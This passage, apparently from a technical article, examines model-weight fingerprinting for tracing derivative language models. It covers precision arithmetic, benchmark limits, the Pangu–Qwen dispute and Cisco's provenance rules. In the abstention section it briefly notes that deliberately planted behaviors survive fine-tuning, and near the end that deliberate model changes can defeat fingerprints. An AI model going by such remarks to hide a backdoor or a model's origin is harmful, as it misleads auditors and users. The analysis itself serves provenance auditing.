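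The measure also counts all Qwen models alike, so even a very high share wouldn't show which one was the parent. The share can be low even for a true descendant. Nemotron models that descend from the same Qwen model may be each other's closest relatives, but the study counts them as Nvidia's. The 22 Qwen descendants in Cisco's catalog could take up many of one another's 15 places. Although 36 Nemotron models appear in both tests, the researchers compared group averages and didn't check whether the two methods agreed about each model.

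Chang and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The size of the enrichment depends on which models are in each catalog. Many of the Nemotron models are variants from the same series, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. The groups come from public documentation, which may be incomplete or wrong.

Cisco's rules for naming a model's parent require official documentation of the parent and the method, a check of the model files, or an authoritative outside analysis. Cisco recommends using fingerprints to decide which models to examine more closely.

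## How often a flag would be wrong

When a company uses fingerprints to choose which models to examine, some of the models it picks will be unrelated to its own. A fingerprint test's false positive rate is the share of unrelated models it flags, its recall is the share of derivatives it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged models that are derivatives. Studies usually report recall and the false positive rate, but a developer who receives a flag needs to know the precision.

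### Why precision depends on the models scanned

Precision depends on how common derivatives are among the models that someone scans. If p is the share of derivatives, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Take a test with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The following two groups are illustrations with invented figures.

Suppose developers claim to have trained 10,000 models independently, but 100 of them (1%) are really derivatives. The test flags 95 of the derivatives. It also wrongly flags 99 (1%) of the other 9,900 models, so a flag in this group is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

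If a million models have no documented parent and 60% of them are derivatives, the test flags 570,000 derivatives and 4,000 unrelated models. Its precision of 99.3% is excellent for drawing a map, but it still mislabels 4,000 models.

A stricter threshold produces fewer false flags but misses more derivatives. The table also includes a stricter version of the test, with 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate.

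| Models scanned (illustration) | Test | True flags | False flags | Missed derivatives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 claiming independence, 1% derivatives | ordinary | 95 | 99 | 5 | 49% |
| The same | strict | 80 | 10 | 20 | 89% |
| 1 million undocumented, 60% derivatives | ordinary | 570,000 | 4,000 | 30,000 | 99.3% |
| The same | strict | 480,000 | 400 | 120,000 | 99.9% |

Among the models whose makers claim independence, the strict test removes 89 false flags and misses 15 more derivatives. Among the undocumented models, it removes 3,600 false flags but misses 90,000 more derivatives, which is a poor trade for most purposes.

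Published precision figures need the same adjustment. Help Net Security put the precision of Cisco's toolkit at 98.1%, but about half the pairs in that test were related. The toolkit made one false match among the 56 unrelated pairs, a false positive rate of about 1.8%. At that rate, the group of 10,000 models would produce about 177 false flags and 95 true ones, for a precision of about 35%.

A second test on the flagged models can remove most of the false flags. If it has the same error rates as the first test and its mistakes are independent, about 90 of the 95 true flags and only one of the 99 false ones would remain. But two tests often make the same mistakes. If two models look alike because one company built both with the same recipe, several kinds of weight summary may show the similarity.

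### Comparing each model with many bases

A scan usually compares each model with a whole catalog, and every comparison is another chance of a false match. With 37 bases, the number in modelDNA's catalog, a 1% false positive rate per comparison becomes

1 − 0.99³⁷ = 31%

per model, if the errors are independent. With the roughly 150 bases in Cisco's catalog, it would be 78%. In the group of 10,000 models, a 31% rate would produce about 3,100 false flags, and only 3% of all flags would be right.

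Real errors are probably not independent. A model that happens to resemble one Llama version is likely to resemble the others, so the same few models may cause most of the false matches. If the same 1% of models caused all of them, the rate per model would stay at 1%. Filtering the bases by design also reduces false matches, because a model compared with only five bases has at most a 5% chance of one.

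To keep the false positive rate at 1% per model with 37 independent comparisons, a test would need a rate of about 0.027% per comparison, or one in 3,700. None of the small tests of weight fingerprints comes close to demonstrating a rate that low.

### What a small benchmark can establish

modelDNA wrongly matched none of the 107 unrelated pairs in its benchmark. To see what this says about its true false positive rate, f, one can ask how high f could be before such a clean result became unlikely. The chance of 107 correct results in a row is (1 − f)¹⁰⁷, which falls to 5% when f is 2.8%. The result is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 2.8%. The same calculation for the 13 derivatives, all of which modelDNA matched, shows only that its recall is probably above 79%.

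If a test makes no errors in n comparisons, the upper limit on its error rate is roughly 3/n. Bin Adil and Aamir had planned a benchmark of 300 pairs, but even if all 300 were unrelated and produced no errors, the limit would fall only to 1%. To show the rate is below one in 3,700, they would need about 11,000 unrelated pairs without an error. They say the perfect score means "no errors at this scale".

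These limits assume independent pairs, but the 107 pairs reuse the same 13 models and eight bases. If one base is unusually distinctive, every pair that includes it will be easy, so the 107 pairs provide less information than 107 independent pairs would.

Cisco's result is even less certain, because one error in 56 unrelated pairs is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 8%. The benchmark also used a threshold of 0.70, which falls in the middle of the range the toolkit labels "Weak Match" (0.65 to 0.75), so it treated some weak matches as related and others as unrelated. A user therefore can't tell from the published error rates how often a weak match, or a high-confidence one, is wrong.

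The choice of unrelated pairs matters as much as their number. A language model and an image model are easy to tell apart, but two language models of the same size from one company are much harder. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) compared several fingerprints on LeaFBench, a public benchmark. Standard-deviation curves, the kind of evidence that critics used against Huawei, found 99.2% of related pairs when the threshold allowed 1% false positives. That figure does not apply to thresholds that allow fewer false positives, or to harder pairs.

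### Benchmarks without certain answers

To measure errors, researchers need to know which models are related, and most rely on what uploaders declare. Qiu and colleagues, for example, built their benchmark of 455 models from explicit derivation links and drew the unrelated candidates at random from the other models. If one of those candidates was an undeclared relative, correctly flagging it would have counted as an error.

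Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 pairs labeled unrelated, and 20 of them are undeclared relatives. A perfect test would flag those 20 and appear to have a false positive rate of 2%. A program that only read the model cards would flag none of them and appear better. If developers then raised the perfect test's threshold until its apparent false positive rate fell below 1%, the test would start to miss undeclared derivatives, which a scan is supposed to find.

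False declarations likewise make a good test's recall look too low. More seriously, a benchmark of declared derivatives leaves out models whose origin someone tried to hide. Recall on those models could be much lower than the published figure.

Wu and colleagues treated some apparent false positives as discoveries of relationships missing from the records. But if researchers can explain every unexpected match this way, no result could count as an error in their test. They need other evidence to decide each case, such as identical files, training records or confirmation from the developer.

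Bin Adil and Aamir used publishers' documentation, which is more reliable than a stranger's entry but still depends on developers' accounts of their own work. This approach is feasible only for well-known models. Thakur and Khoury avoided the problem by training their own models, but most of these were far smaller than the ones people argue about.

Documentation is sometimes unclear even for famous models. Zhang and Goldstein could not tell from Alibaba's technical report whether the company had made Qwen2.5-7B by training Qwen2-7B further, so any label a benchmark gives this pair is a guess. Chang and colleagues likewise warn that the lack of documented descent from Qwen doesn't prove that the Google and Meta models they used for comparison are independent of it.

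Anyone running a large scan could estimate its precision by checking a random sample of its flags. If they checked 300 and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the precision was at least 99%, without knowing how common derivatives were. Estimating recall is harder because they would have to look for missed derivatives among the models the scan had not flagged.

### The Pangu dispute

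Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025 (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). On 4 July a group called HonestAGI posted an analysis of the model on GitHub. In the paper presenting that analysis, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued that Huawei had made the model by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means copying an ordinary model's weights into a larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and training the result further.

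Their evidence came from the four main matrices (query, key, value and output) in the attention part of each layer. They calculated the standard deviation of each matrix's weights in every layer, which gave four curves per model running from the first layer to the last. They rescaled each curve to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then correlated it with the matching curve from the other model. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. The curves for the feed-forward matrices, which make up most of the rest of each layer, also looked alike.

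To show that this was unusual, Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models. Most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7, but those within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so some models that probably came from separate training runs had scores not far below Pangu's. The paper's main comparison for the feed-forward curves was a single pair of Qwen models, which looked different.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab as saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, the lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had properly credited the open-source code it used. Someone deleted the analysis from GitHub, but archived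 copies survived. Outsiders can't check the denial without training records, such as copies of the model saved early on.

If the standard deviation rises from layer to layer in both models, the curves will correlate strongly whatever the individual weights are. For instance, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 3, 5 have a correlation of 0.98. Yoon and colleagues calculated p-values for their correlations, but an ordinary p-value for a correlation is used to test whether two curves are uncorrelated. Many unrelated models have correlated curves, so a tiny p-value would not show that two models share an origin.

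In the later tests by Chen and colleagues, five of 27 unrelated pairs (19%) scored above 0.927. With so few pairs, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 38%.

The conclusion depends heavily on which unrelated pairs are used as the background. Suppose that before seeing the correlation, someone thought there was a 10% chance that Pangu derived from Qwen, and that every real derivative would score at least 0.927. The correlation would raise that probability to 99% if one in 1,000 unrelated pairs also scored that high, but only to about 38% if 19% of them did.

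The score that a real derivative of this kind would get is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tunes scored 0.999 or more against their base models by the same method, so 0.927 would be surprisingly low for a fine-tune. But Huawei was alleged to have upcycled Qwen and then trained it on about 13 trillion tokens, which could change the curves much more than fine-tuning does. Yoon and colleagues showed that the curves of Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, a documented upcycled model, still resembled those of its parent, but one example is not enough to establish a range. A convincing test would need scores from a set of unrelated pairs and from a set of derivatives altered just as heavily.

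Zhang and Goldstein take a different approach and calculate how unlikely a match would be between models with separate random starts. They take the vocabulary entries that two models share and find the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's. If the models have a common origin, this rotation should be close to a simple reordering of the dimensions, and usually there is no reordering at all. Let n be the number of dimensions and c the overlap between the rotation and the closest reordering, with a maximum of n. The p-value is then at most about

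n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) corrects for the program picking the best of all possible reorderings. With 896 dimensions, the formula gives a value below 1 only when c exceeds about 102. For a descendant of Qwen2.5-0.5B that the researchers trained with a new vocabulary, c was 325.9 and the p-value was about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

A p-value that small would remain significant even after comparing all pairs of models on Hugging Face. But it rules out only chance matches, and it depends on the assumption that the best rotation between unrelated models is completely random. To test whether shared data could also cause a match, the researchers trained four small models, using two random starts and two datasets. Models with the same start matched, and models with different starts did not, even when trained on the same data. The method therefore distinguishes shared weights from shared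 data, but it would also match two models that began from the same random numbers, even if neither descends from the other.

Zhang and Goldstein compared 25 models and listed Pangu Pro MoE among the "models of unclear origin". They say their method is not designed to make direct accusations and that people should handle its findings with legal and ethical care. Yoon and colleagues went much further, alleging copyright violation and fabricated documentation and suggesting that the model's main contributors probably knew. A correlation between weights cannot establish what Huawei's staff knew. The 0.927 figure was a good reason to compare the two models more closely, but by itself it does not show that one derives from the other.

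### When to abstain

To avoid false accusations, Bin Adil and Aamir won't release a version of modelDNA that wrongly matches any of the independent models in their artificial tests. modelDNA reports an inconsistency only if the weights strongly contradict an explicit claim by the uploader. It never treats an empty base_model field as an inconsistency.

How cautious a test should be depends on the costs of its mistakes. Let p be the probability that a model is a derivative, F the cost of a false flag and M the cost of a missed derivative. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and staying silent has an expected cost of pM, so flagging is better when

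p > F / (F + M)

If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed derivative, the threshold is 0.90, the same as modelDNA's. A security team looking for copies of a dangerous model might consider a miss four times as bad as an unnecessary inspection, which would lower the threshold to 0.20. A score between 0.20 and 0.90 could therefore justify an inspection but not a public accusation.

This rule works only if p is the actual probability for the model in question. A program's estimate reflects the mix of related and unrelated pairs that its developers used to fit it. If they used equal numbers of both, an output of 0.90 means that the evidence is nine times as likely for a related pair as for an unrelated one. In a group where 1% of models are derivatives, the same evidence gives a probability of about 8%. Bin Adil and Aamir themselves warn users not to take modelDNA's exact probabilities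 too seriously.

Abstaining also does harm, usually to people other than the accused developer. If a base model has a hidden flaw, each missed derivative can stay in use after everyone has been told to replace the original. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which deliberately planted behaviors survived further training, so renaming and fine-tuning a model don't make it safe. Developers who require credit for their work can go uncredited when a cautious test abstains. That caution protects uploaders who hide a model's origin as well as those who did nothing wrong.

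A tool can reduce these losses by reporting uncertain cases without calling them matches. modelDNA's "suggestive" label, for example, gives a security team something to follow up. Such a label can still damage a developer's reputation if someone publishes it without explaining what it means.

Publishing background distributions helps at every level of confidence. modelDNA prints each score beside the scores of unrelated pairs in its database. Bin Adil and Aamir explain this choice with the Pangu dispute, in which people argued for days about a score of 0.927 with no background scores to compare it to. But the background has to fit the case. A useful one would include independent models of similar size and design, some from the same company, and come with the number of pairs.

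### Cisco's standard of evidence

In 2026, Cisco published its Model Provenance Constitution, a set of rules for deciding when to call two models related. The rules require a causal chain connecting the models' trained weights. Further training, merging, pruning, quantization and exact copying all count. Formal distillation also counts, so some models that Cisco would correctly call related have no arrow between them in a lineage graph.

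The rules also list eight kinds of resemblance that don't count. They include independent reproductions of the same design, such as OpenLLaMA and Llama-2, different sizes in one series, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and two training runs that share only a random start. Such a pair of runs could have an extremely small p-value in Zhang and Goldstein's test and still be independent under Cisco's rules.

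Cisco accepts as evidence official documentation that names the parent and the method, verification of the model files (through matching hashes, a layer-by-layer comparison or a script that reproduces the derivation), or an outside analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. A similar design or name is not enough, and Chang and colleagues point out that statistical similarity between weights is not enough either. In ambiguous cases, Cisco labels the models independent, arguing that a false match can immediately lead to a license claim or a security alert, while manual reviews and audits can catch a missed relationship later.

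That argument is strongest for a company checking a few dozen models before using them. On a public hub with millions of models, nobody will manually review most of them, so a missed derivative may never be found. Calling a model "independent" also overstates the evidence. The label "undetermined" would protect developers from false accusations just as well, without implying that anyone had shown their models to be independent.

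Some of the boundaries are also unclear. A layer-by-layer comparison counts as verification, but it often produces a similarity score, which doesn't count on its own. A reasonable reading is that thousands of matching weights in the same positions can verify a copy, but a match between summary curves cannot. The condition "peer-reviewed or widely cited" is weaker than it sounds, because people can cite an analysis to dispute it. Several later studies cite the Pangu analysis, but that doesn't make its conclusion correct.

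Cisco's own toolkit doesn't fully follow these rules, because its "Confirmed Match" label can be based on a shared design alone. Anyone using the toolkit to support an accusation should check whether a match came from the weights or only from the configuration files.

### What a defensible flag should state

A flag should identify the exact versions of both models, because an owner can replace the weights without changing a repository's name. It should also specify whether the two models are thought to be related, whether one is thought to be an ancestor of the other, or whether one is thought to be the direct parent. It is much easier to find evidence that two models are related than evidence that one is the other's direct parent.

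Each flag should come with its score, the number of unrelated pairs the tester measured, and how many of those pairs scored at least as high. It should also include how many possible ancestors the program tried, what share of the scanned models are likely to be derivatives, and how the tester established the correct answers used to measure the error rate. If the threshold was set on the same pairs used to measure the error rate, the tester should disclose that.

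Anyone running a test that uses prompts or other inputs should settle on those inputs before seeing the results. *SELF* reports that some published fingerprints can make unrelated models look similar, depending on the inputs. Deliberate changes to a model can also defeat some fingerprints, so the lack of a match doesn't prove that two models are unrelated.

The flag should include the explanations that the test can't rule out, what the uploader declared, and any reply from them. Other people should be able to repeat the comparison with the same program, catalog and settings.

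In the six-model example, F is an unlabeled re-upload of C, which is a fine-tune of A. Suppose a program's catalog contains A but not C. With invented test results, a defensible flag for F could read:

The weights of F, in the version uploaded on 3 May, have a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with A's, which is consistent with descent from A. We measured 3,000 independent pairs of the same design, and none scored above 0.20, so the false positive rate for such pairs is probably below 0.1%. We compared F with 37 bases, and only A matched. The comparison does not show whether F comes directly from A or from another of A's descendants. F's uploader has declared no parent and has not yet replied to our questions.
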